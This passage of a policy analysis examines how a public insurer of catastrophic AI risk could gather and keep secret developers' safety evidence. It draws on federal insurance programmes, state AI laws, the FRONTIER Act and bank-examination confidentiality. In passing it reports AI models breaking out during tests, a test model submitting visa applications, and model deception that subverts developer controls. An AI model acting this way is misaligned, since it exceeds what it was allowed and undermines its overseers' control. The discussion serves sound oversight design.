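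A federal insurer would have its own statute and regulations, and courts enforce those strictly. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers told a local committee that they were reseeding 400 acres of wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable, but the agency's regulations excluded reseeded wheat. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency owed nothing for the reseeded acres, because people who deal with the government have to know the limits of its officials' authority. An AI developer could likewise be unable to rely on an official's informal assurance about what it could leave out of an application or who would see the file.

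Voiding a backstop policy because the developer lied would punish the victims. Suppose a careless developer whose fair premium is $180 million poses as a careful one and pays $20 million, then causes a $20 billion loss that bankrupts it. If the insurer rescinds the policy, it returns the $20 million and pays no claims, so the victims, who did not lie, recover almost nothing.

Britain's Insurance Act 2015 softens the rule for misstatements that are neither deliberate nor reckless. If the insurer would have charged a higher premium, it can pay the same fraction of the claim as it received of that premium. In the example, that fraction is one-ninth, so the insurer would pay about $2.2 billion and leave victims $17.8 billion short. For a deliberate lie, the insurer could pay nothing and keep the premium.

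Congress has avoided this result in other insurance programmes. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures traditional company pensions, must keep guaranteeing basic benefits even if a plan fails to pay its premium. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation ends a bank's insurance, existing deposits stay covered for six months to two years. Many states also stop motor insurers from rescinding compulsory cover against an injured third party after a crash.

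An AI backstop could likewise pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer. But the developer may have no money left, so this remedy would deter false answers least in the worst disasters. The insurer therefore has to detect and punish false answers before a loss occurs.

The False Claims Act might help deter developers from lying to the insurer. It makes a company liable for three times the government's loss if it knowingly uses a false record to reduce what it owes the government, and a premium due to a federal insurer would probably count. In the example, the lie saves the developer $160 million a year and the triple damages come to $480 million, so lying loses money on average if the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The Act also lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives a developer's staff a reason to report the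 lie.

Honest mistakes need different treatment from deliberate false answers. Anthropic first counted three break-ins by its models during tests, and later found a fourth. A developer that wrote "three" on an application would have given a false answer in good faith. If that voided its cover, developers would have good reason not to check their records again. A better rule would let them correct an answer without penalty within a fixed number of days, and let the insurer adjust the price. An applicant's duty to disclose normally ends when the policy begins, but AI models can change within weeks, so the contract would also have to extend that duty through the policy year.

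### How existing federal insurers protect what they demand

Under 29 U.S.C. 1310, employers must give the PBGC audited financial statements and data on their pension plans each year if, broadly, one of the plans has less than 80 per cent of the money it needs, or if they have missed or postponed large contributions. The same section exempts these filings from FOIA and provides that "no such information or documentary material may be made public", except where it is relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding". Congress can still obtain the filings.

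Two features of this model would suit an AI insurer. The demand falls on the employers most likely to cause a claim, and the protection is in the same section as the demand, so neither can take effect without the other. The exception for court proceedings would suit it less well, because lawsuits are a large part of what AI developers fear. The penalty would also be too small. The statute originally set it at up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and it has since been raised for inflation. That would do little to deter a developer that could save $160 million in premiums by withholding a document.

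The Treasury's terrorism-insurance data calls are also compulsory. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act established the arrangement in which a contractor removes insurers' names, and it requires the contractor to keep non-public information confidential. Anonymity would not work for an underwriter pricing one developer's policy. Under the Act, giving data to the Treasury "shall not constitute a waiver of" any privilege that already applies, but the Act expressly leaves FOIA in force.

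Before asking insurers for data, the Treasury must also check whether state regulators or other agencies already have it and could supply it in time. If so, the Act requires the Treasury to get the data from them.

Crop insurance is closer to what a public underwriter would do, since farmers hand over individual records to obtain individual cover. Under 7 U.S.C. 1502(c), officials, private insurers, their contractors and "any other person" may not "disclose to the public information furnished by a producer", although statistics that do not identify anyone may be published. A farmer may consent to wider disclosure, but the government cannot make consent a condition of receiving benefits. If an AI backstop reinsured private companies, it would need a similar secrecy rule that also bound those companies.

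A farmer without adequate yield records can still buy cover under the crop programme, but the insurer assigns a yield that may be as low as 65 per cent of the figure it uses for the area. The lower yield reduces the farmer's guarantee, which gives the farmer a reason to keep better records. An AI insurer could similarly assume a high risk wherever a developer declined to answer a question.

None of these programmes uses secret technical evidence to price one company's risk. Deposit insurance comes closer, because its premiums depend partly on supervisors' confidential ratings of banks. The three statutes still contain most of the provisions a public AI insurer would need: an exemption from FOIA, a non-waiver rule and a duty of secrecy that binds private partners.

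### What AI law already collects

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers to report some of the information an underwriter would want. A frontier developer, meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

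The incident reports would leave out much of what an underwriter needs. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in "death or bodily injury", so a thief could copy a developer's weights without causing a reportable incident. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it raises catastrophic risk and the model was subverting its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A report need contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

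An insurer could probably receive the incident reports. According to the codified section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California may send them to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. That list would include a federal insurer and might include a state insurer, but would not include a private reinsurer.

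SB 53 does not include the quarterly summaries of internal use among the documents the state may pass on, though they are arguably more valuable, given Anthropic's view of the risks of internal use. It also limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know". An insurer would be safer requiring developers to send it copies directly as a condition of cover.

Sending a report to a federal agency also changes its legal protection. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, but that exemption does not bind federal agencies. A state law also cannot satisfy FOIA's Exemption 3, which requires a federal statute. The insurer would have to rely on another exemption or get Congress to write one.

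SB 53 could help an insurer even if the insurer never received a report. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban applies regardless of who receives the statement, so it could cover a false answer on an insurance application. However, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the premium at stake in the example.

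New York's RAISE Act has a closer institutional link to insurance. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. That department also regulates the state's insurers, so the same agency would hold AI incident reports and have actuaries on its staff. But holding a report as a safety regulator does not automatically allow an agency to use it to price a policy, so an insurer would want that permission in writing.

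Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute. As with those laws, whether an insurer could receive the reports would depend on whom the state may send them to, for what purposes, and whether they stay protected from public-records requests once shared.

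Federal arrangements depend on consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

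The terms of this access were slow to become public. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, still urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework that supports the order. An insurer cannot assume that permission to test a model for national security includes permission to use the results for pricing. It would need each developer's consent or a statute allowing that use.

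Incident reporting to the federal government is also developing without a new law. The White House task force demanded immediate reports in October after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force then began planning a permanent reporting system under Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. If it wants an insurer to use these reports one day, the easiest time to get developers' agreement is before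 the system starts.

The auditors promised under the September accord may produce the richest evidence, but an insurer has no right to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and Trump has called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

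Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The five dated commitments also do not include giving the findings to the government. Each developer will presumably hire its auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which the developer could waive. A public underwriter could therefore make cover conditional on the developer handing over the full audit report and allowing the auditor to answer questions. The underwriter would also have to ask about the scope of the audit, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

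### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a House bill now before Congress, would turn some of these voluntary practices into duties. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license IVOs, but it would not create an insurer. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

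LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day and no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The full House had therefore not voted on the FRONTIER Act by then, whether or not it was one of the 11.

Under the bill, a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would have access to unredacted materials, records, staff and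 systems, and everything else "reasonably necessary" for its work. It would have to report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously at least every six months.

Developers could limit how these reviewers handle secrets. The bill expressly allows a developer to restrict the annual auditor from taking notes and from copying or removing documents, and to insist that the review take place at the developer's premises. The security rules a developer sets for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must also describe any material limit on its access. An insurer should copy this reporting requirement, because a clean report means little if the reviewer could not see the evidence. It should not copy the restriction on notes in full, because it would need a dated record of what its reviewers saw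 to show later that a developer's answer was false.

An insurer could not work out what premium to charge from an IVO's approval. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a 0.9 per cent annual chance of disaster, while a less useful one failed with a 0.1 per cent chance. The insurer pays for the disaster and receives none of the benefits, so it needs the evidence behind the IVO's judgement more than the judgement.

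The public insurer would also have little recourse if the IVO was careless. The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from claims over losses from the catastrophic risks of models they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. An insurer that paid out $20 billion after relying on a negligent assessment could not recover the money from the IVO.

**Incident reports.** A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The definition is wider than California's because it counts theft of model weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore cover many of the near misses that an underwriter most wants to know about. A deadline would not help with incidents the developer has not noticed, such as Anthropic's fourth case.

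A report would need to give only the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and an insurer would also want to know which safeguards were in force and how many comparable runs had no problems. Failing to report would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. At the maximum penalty, the fines would take 160 days to match the $160 million a developer might save in a year by looking safer than it is.

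A developer would have to publish each IVO report, but could redact material to the extent reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, safety, privacy or its methods of preventing risk. It would have to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of any redaction they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the bill's standard, and could read the unredacted text in private.

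Neither an insurer nor a member of the public could request that review. The review also would not cover the annual audit reports, and the bill's rules for those reports seem inconsistent. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to resolve this inconsistency before anyone designed an insurer that relies on those reports.

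The bill would let the Under Secretary see unredacted IVO reports and their supporting materials on request, but it has no clause for passing them to an insurer. It restricts incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know the information", and an underwriter in another department might not qualify. The developer could still give the insurer its own copies under an insurance contract. However, the bill's FOIA exemption protects only IVO material disclosed to the Under Secretary, so copies held by a federal insurer would need separate protection.

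The bill could also prevent the use of state law to obtain this information. It would stop states from enforcing requirements that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan with a three-year ban, but the ban in the July bill has no end date. The ban could also apply to a state law that made AI insurance compulsory and required every developer to provide model access.

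A federal insurer would face a different obstacle when it tried to enforce its terms. The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict or place conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If cover were compulsory, withdrawing it for that reason could in effect halt the model, and the developer could sue. No other law would authorise the withdrawal unless it expressly referred to the bill's section on emergency orders. Congress would therefore have to include that reference in any statute creating the insurer. Otherwise, the insurer might learn of an imminent danger and be unable to withdraw cover in response.

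## How bank supervisors keep examination records secret

American bank supervision is the closest existing model for a public underwriter that must keep its evidence secret. Examiners write confidential reports on banks, and a government insurer uses the ratings in those reports to set premiums. The system has existed long enough to have had publicly known failures.

Three federal agencies conduct most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the rest. The FDIC also insures deposits at banks in all three groups, normally up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank.

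### What counts as confidential supervisory information

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is, broadly, anything a supervisor learns or concludes about a bank while supervising it and may lawfully withhold from the public. The main example is the examination report, which lists the bank's weaknesses and ratings. Letters between examiners and the bank, enforcement files and the agency's internal memos usually count too.

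Each agency has its own definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve's covers non-public information that falls under FOIA's Exemption 8 and that the Fed creates or obtains through supervision, investigation or enforcement, along with anything derived from it. The OCC's current rule uses a wider category, "non-public OCC information", which covers anything the agency creates or obtains in its work and may withhold under FOIA. The OCC (2026) has proposed making CSI a subset of that category. Its example is confidential information about the OCC's own finances, which would stay in the wider category but would not be CSI.

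The FDIC's current rule refers to "exempt records". The agency's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would replace that term with "confidential information", meaning any FDIC record or information exempt from FOIA and anything derived from it. The three definitions largely overlap for an examination report. Their differences matter more for documents in which a bank discusses what its examiners told it.

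### A report the bank may read but not publish

A bank's examination report is confidential supervisory information (CSI). It belongs to the supervisor, and the bank may not freely disclose it. The bank can't advertise an excellent rating, for example, and it needs permission to show a poor one to a worried investor. By contrast, a company that gives a trade secret to the government can normally still publish it, because the confidentiality protects the company.

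Under the OCC's current rule, a bank needs approval before disclosing non-public OCC information to outsiders, with exceptions for its lawyers, auditors and some consultants. The FDIC is stricter and requires approval for almost every disclosure outside the bank, apart from certain examination materials that may go to a parent company. The Federal Reserve relaxed its rule in 2020. Banks it supervises can now share confidential supervisory information without its approval with affiliates and, under written agreements, with lawyers, auditors and some other service providers.

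A bank's ordinary files remain its own under these restrictions. In the OCC's example, a bank may disclose the copy of a business plan on its own computers, even though the copy it gives examiners is CSI while the OCC holds it. Under the proposal, the restrictions do not cover a document that the bank made or collected for its own business and still has, provided that the bank did not prepare it in response to supervision and it does not contain or summarise the supervisors' feedback.

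Board minutes are harder to classify because a bank's directors keep them for the bank's own purposes but may record in them what examiners criticised. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), doubts that either agency's proposed wording would make such mixed documents much easier to classify.

The government's claim to own the information is also weaker than the current rules suggest. The OCC warns in its rule that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 641, which punishes theft of government property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not property or a "thing of value" under that statute. The OCC now wants to drop the warning, partly because of recent case law and partly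 because the warning deters banks from lawful disclosures. It would also claim to own only the records it holds, while keeping the power to restrict what others do with their copies.

### The bank examination privilege

The CSI rules govern what banks may disclose voluntarily. In a lawsuit, however, a court can order a party to hand over documents. Bank supervisors can resist such orders by invoking the bank examination privilege, which courts developed to protect frank exchanges between examiners and banks.

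The federal appeals court in Washington described the limits of the bank examination privilege in 1992, when shareholders suing the bank holding company Fleet/Norstar sought supervisory records from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The privilege protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, and banks' responses to them. It does not protect purely factual material, which the agency must produce if it can separate it from the opinions. A court can also order disclosure of the opinions for good cause. It considers how relevant the records are, whether the evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future.

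The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it, and cannot rely on it if the agency chooses not to. In *In re Bankers Trust Co.* (1995), a federal appeals court in Ohio held that the Federal Reserve could not use a regulation to make a bank disobey a court's order to produce documents. Procter & Gamble had sued Bankers Trust over derivatives and asked for Fed documents in the bank's possession, and the bank argued that the Fed's rules forbade it to hand them over. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the privilege.

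A public AI underwriter could not count on this privilege, because courts created it for bank supervision. Congress would have to give the underwriter an equivalent, and could copy the distinction between opinion and fact. An underwriter's note that a developer's monitoring is poor would then have some protection, while the log of a failed test would not. The developer's own legal privileges are a separate issue, which banking law handles for banks with a non-waiver rule.

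### How secret ratings enter a public premium

Examiners use the CAMELS system to grade a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5. They also give the bank a composite grade, which reflects their overall judgement and need not equal the average of the six.

The FDIC uses these grades in two pricing methods. According to S&P Global, the first is for smaller banks, whose assets are below $10 billion and whose deposits the FDIC has covered for five years or more. Under the formula in *Section 327.16*, LegalFix's copy of the regulation, the FDIC multiplies each of seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the six grades by a fixed number, then adds the results to a uniform amount. The composite grade then sets a minimum and maximum rate. Capital and management each count for a quarter of the weighted average,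 according to CustomsMobile's version of the rule.

The second method uses a scorecard and applies to larger banks. Suppose a bank has an assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its equity, of $10 billion. Its assets must exceed $10 billion, so this method applies. Each basis point, or hundredth of one per cent, costs the bank $1 million a year. Its initial rate can be from 5 to 32 basis points, so its annual premium can be from $5 million to $32 million before some final adjustments.

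The FDIC first converts the bank's weighted average grade, *C*, into a score:

CAMELS score = 25 + (20/3) × (*C*² − 1), up to a maximum of 100

This score makes up 30 per cent of the bank's performance score. Measures of how well the bank could withstand losses on its assets make up 50 per cent, and measures of how well it could withstand a loss of funding make up 20 per cent. The FDIC multiplies the result by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that reflects how much a failure would cost the insurance fund. For total scores between 30 and 90, the initial rate in basis points is:

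Rate = 5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (total score/100)³ − 0.0385)

The table is for a bank that scores 50 on both financial measures and has a loss factor of 1, so only the secret grades vary.

| Component grades | CAMELS score | Total score | Rate (basis points) | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 25 | 42.5 | 6.9 | $6.9 million |
| All 2 | 45 | 48.5 | 8.3 | $8.3 million |
| All 2, except 3 for management | 52.1 | 50.6 | 9.0 | $9.0 million |
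| All 3 | 78.3 | 58.5 | 11.7 | $11.7 million |
| All 4 | 100 | 65 | 14.5 | $14.5 million |

A downgrade from 2 to 3 in every component costs this bank about $3.3 million a year, and a downgrade in management alone costs about $600,000. The FDIC can also move a large bank's total score by up to 15 points if the formula misses something important. If this bank kept its 2s, adding 15 points to its score would cost it about $5.5 million, more than the downgrade in every component.

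Banks lobby over grades that cost them money. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* describes them urging regulators to set sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps abolish management ratings. An AI developer would have an even stronger reason to contest its grade, because more money could depend on it. In the earlier illustration, the careless developer's fair premium was nine times the careful developer's. The secret grades in the table only roughly double the bank's premium, because 70 per cent of its performance score comes from financial measures. There are no comparable measures of the danger from AI, so an underwriter's confidential judgement would have to determine much more of the price.

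In June 2026 the FDIC also proposed lowering initial rates for small banks by 2 basis points and raising the small-bank threshold to $30 billion, according to the Kansas City Fed. S&P Global counts 76 banks that would move into the small-bank group. The bank in the example would probably be one of them, so the composite grade would start to set limits on its rate.

According to an FDIC history of its premiums, Congress barred the FDIC for nearly ten years from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once the insurance fund reached a certain level. Risk-based pricing therefore applied to only a few institutions. An AI fund would be particularly vulnerable to a rule that stopped premiums when the fund looked full, because it could go decades without a claim.

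A bank's insurance premium can reveal its confidential supervisory grade. The formula for small banks' premiums is public, and so are the financial ratios that go into it, so anyone who also knew a bank's exact rate could often calculate its weighted average grade. The FDIC's rules therefore also treat the part of a bank's pricing classification that reflects supervisors' ratings as confidential.

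The problem would be worse for AI because there are so few developers. If the underwriter set premiums by grade, publishing a developer's premium would reveal its grade. Publishing only the total would not help if the underwriter insured two developers, since each could subtract its own premium to find the other's. The underwriter would have to either keep premiums secret, which makes a subsidy harder to spot, or accept that the public will learn roughly how it rates each developer.

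### The 2026 proposals

The FDIC published its proposal on 30 June 2026 and the OCC followed on 5 August. Both proposals would let banks share confidential information with specified recipients without asking first. Comments closed on 5 October, and neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December. The Federal Reserve does not appear to have proposed changes of its own, though Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticised broad designations of confidential supervisory information in January.

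| | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The bank's business | Effective supervision |
| Affiliates | Yes, without a confidentiality agreement | The same |
| Service providers | Yes, including consultants and technology firms | Yes, if incorporated in the US and under contract; the bank must keep a log |
| Future senior executives | People who have received a job offer | Candidates at interview stage, one at a time for each post, with board approval |
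| Possible merger partners | Up to three insured banks in five years, with no cap once a merger agreement exists | Up to three for each transaction |
| Majority shareholders | Yes | Under consideration |
| Non-profit bodies | No, but the FDIC asks for views | Yes, for anonymised statistics or a trade association's advocacy |
| Sharing by a parent company | Yes, on the same terms as the bank | Under consideration |
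| Records at least 25 years old | The bank may disclose them | The OCC will generally release them on request |

Simpson Thacher reads the OCC's cap on merger partners as two, but the OCC's explanation gives three. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), it is unclear whether the OCC's definition of a service provider includes financial technology companies, which the FDIC's definition expressly includes.

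Both agencies would require most recipients outside the bank's corporate group to sign a "qualifying confidentiality agreement", a written contract under American law that limits use of the information to the stated purpose, forbids further disclosure and restricts access to staff who need it. The agency could sue to enforce the contract without having signed it. The OCC would also require recipients to return or destroy the information afterwards, and the agency would have to be told of any violation.

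The OCC would also require service providers to accept its regulation and enforcement as though the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this condition to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The OCC has asked whether the condition is too burdensome.

If a buyer could make a merger conditional on the target bank keeping a good confidential rating, examiners would know that a downgrade might end the deal, and this could distort their examinations. The OCC would therefore require buyers to promise not to mention confidential supervisory information in any agreement with the bank. Buyers would also have to waive legal claims against the OCC over the information and acknowledge that examiners did not write it to help them value the bank. These requirements would reduce the pressure on examiners but not remove it, because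 a buyer could still abandon the deal after reading the report.

The FDIC would apply a "good cause" test to disclosures outside the listed categories. Its officials would consider, among other things, how the recipient intends to use the information, whether it is available elsewhere, whether it includes trade secrets, and whether releasing it could endanger financial stability. The OCC would continue to decide such cases individually.

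The OCC's proposal would also let a national bank give CSI to its insurer, the FDIC, if the FDIC demanded it for setting deposit-insurance premiums, handling a failure or carrying out backup supervision. The bank would have to send the OCC a copy first, and the OCC would have 15 days to object. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision for IVO reports.

CSBS, the association of state bank regulators, warns that a bank with both state and federal supervisors may mistake a state agency's confidential records for the FDIC's. It wants the final rule to protect the state records from accidental disclosure. AI developers that report to California, New York and a federal insurer could make the same mistake, especially if they send all three similar accounts of one incident.

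Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that supervisors have also set new limits on how they send and store the most sensitive material, with on-site review as an alternative.

### Secrecy and the 2023 bank failures

Supervisors give two main reasons for keeping CSI secret. The first is candour, since examiners may soften their criticism if they expect it to be published, and banks may volunteer less if their admissions could become public. The second is the danger of a run, in which depositors who hear that a bank is weak withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The OCC accepts both arguments but thinks its current rules give confidentiality too much weight compared with transparency and banks' business needs. It relies mainly on its own experience and comments from the industry, and cites no measurement of how much secrecy increases candour.

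Keeping ratings secret can prevent a poor rating from starting a run, but it does little once depositors can see a bank's weakness for themselves, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. SVB's ratings were still secret, but its published accounts had already shown large paper losses on the bonds it still held.

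The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, had rated it too generously. The Federal Reserve's review, published on 28 April 2023, found that supervisors had kept the bank's ratings satisfactory as it grew rapidly and had not fully appreciated its weaknesses. They downgraded it in the summer of 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The public had not known how many findings there were or how slowly the bank was dealing with them.

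Signature Bank, which the FDIC supervised, failed two days after SVB. In its review, the FDIC blamed poor management but conceded that it could have escalated its concerns sooner.

Publishing the findings earlier might have forced SVB's managers to act, or it might have started the run in 2022. More than 90 per cent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first bad news. Accountability is a stronger argument against secrecy, because an agency that owns the evidence of its own mistakes can usually decide whether to release it. The public learned how supervisors had performed within seven weeks of SVB's failure because the Federal Reserve chose to publish confidential records alongside its review.

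Congress has limited that discretion when a bank's failure is expensive. If the insurance fund suffers a material loss, generally more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must review the failure. Under 12 U.S.C. 1831o(k), the agency must release the report on request and cannot use the FOIA exemption for bank supervision to remove information about the bank, though trade secrets remain protected. The public therefore gets a detailed account of what went wrong in the bank's supervision, but only after the bank has failed.

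Comptroller Jonathan Gould presents the OCC's proposal as a way to improve the public's understanding of supervision. In ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026), he calls public confidence "essential to the proper functioning of our financial system and good government". But most of the new recipients are companies that do business with banks. The public would gain mainly from anonymised statistics and the 25-year limit, under which an examination report from 2022 would stay confidential until 2047.

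Even that limit depends on the agency. The OCC would release old records to anyone who asked, unless a FOIA exemption applied and the OCC found good cause to withhold them. The FDIC's proposal would let a bank disclose its own old records, which would be of little use in the case of a bank like Signature, which no longer exists. Neither proposal would change the Federal Reserve's rule, so neither would open the Fed's files on SVB.

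The 2023 failures also show the limits of pricing on secret ratings. Orrick (2025) reports that, as of September 2025, the FDIC had about $16.7 billion to recover through a special charge on other banks. SVB and Signature had roughly $320 billion in assets, so even at the top initial rate of 32 basis points they would have paid only about $1 billion a year, and it would have taken more than 16 years of premiums to cover that amount. An accurate rating would have been much more useful for making the banks fix their problems than for collecting premiums.

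### Which parts suit an AI underwriter

An AI developer has no depositors who can demand their money overnight, so the argument about runs is weaker for AI. A leaked poor grade could still lead investors to refuse to fund the next training run, or customers to move to a rival. That would happen over weeks or months, giving the developer time to answer the criticism or correct the fault. Some of the reaction would be useful, since a hospital that stops relying on a poorly guarded model reduces the loss the underwriter may have to cover.

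AI has a reason for secrecy that banking mostly lacks. If a developer's low grade for the security of its model weights were published, thieves would know which developer to attack. This is a good reason to hide component grades and the findings behind them. The case for hiding an overall grade is weaker, especially if the grade would be published after the developer has had time to fix the worst problems.

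The argument about candour applies more easily to AI developers. A developer would be unlikely to volunteer examples like those that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring if it expected them to appear on a government website. The underwriter's own staff also need to be candid, and reviewers may hesitate to write down a harsh judgement if they expect it to become public or to prevent a developer from raising its next round of investment.

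**Ownership.** Giving the underwriter control of its grades would stop developers from advertising the good ones and hiding the rest, and would help them refuse investors and customers who demanded to see a grade. The OCC's ban on mentioning CSI in merger agreements would be worth copying for AI investment deals. If an investor promised a developer $10 billion as long as its grade stayed at 2 or better, an underwriter considering a downgrade would know that it might cost the developer far more than a higher premium.

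But applying the banking rule in full would stop developers from disclosing the underwriter's findings without permission. Anthropic has published METR's reviews of its risk reports, with redactions, but it would have needed permission if METR had been a federal supervisor working under banking rules. A developer that learned from the underwriter of a flaw in a shared testing contractor might also need permission to warn its competitors, and the delay could be dangerous. The OCC is considering letting banks share CSI with one another and notify the agency within 15 days afterwards. An AI underwriter would need to give developers at least that much flexibility for urgent security warnings.

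The exclusion for a company's own records would suit AI developers with one change. A developer's test logs would remain its own even after it gave copies to the underwriter, so it could still publish them or show them to a state regulator, and a court could still order it to produce them. But the OCC's exclusion does not cover documents that a bank prepares in response to supervision. If the same limit applied to insurance applications, a developer's answers would be secret even in its own files. The developer might then refuse to give California the same facts, claiming that they belonged to the federal underwriter. A narrower rule would restrict disclosure of the underwriter's questions, grades and opinions, and leave the underlying facts under the developer's control.

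The confidentiality agreements would suit a backstop that worked through private insurers. A reinsurer could read a developer's file for a single stated purpose, under a contract the government could enforce directly. The OCC's requirement that service providers submit to its regulation would work less well, because few organisations can review frontier models, and METR or a university group might decline the work if it made them subject to a financial regulator.

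A 25-year limit would be too long for most AI records. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left, most of the criticisms no longer apply, and competitors can learn little about the bank as it is now. The same could be true of an AI developer much sooner, because an audit finding can go out of date within weeks. Releasing the underwriter's grades and reasoning after five years would let outsiders check whether it had priced risk sensibly while the same officials might still be in charge. Some material would have to stay secret for longer, such as the results of biological-weapons tests, which could remain dangerous long after the model that produced them is obsolete.

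The banking requirement for a public review after a large loss would also need to change. The careless developer in the earlier example causes a disaster about once every 111 years, so a review that depended on a payout might never happen. A serious near miss, such as the theft of model weights, could trigger the review instead. An inspector general could then compare the last grade the underwriter gave the developer with what happened, and publish the result without the developer's trade secrets.

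## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles proprietary information

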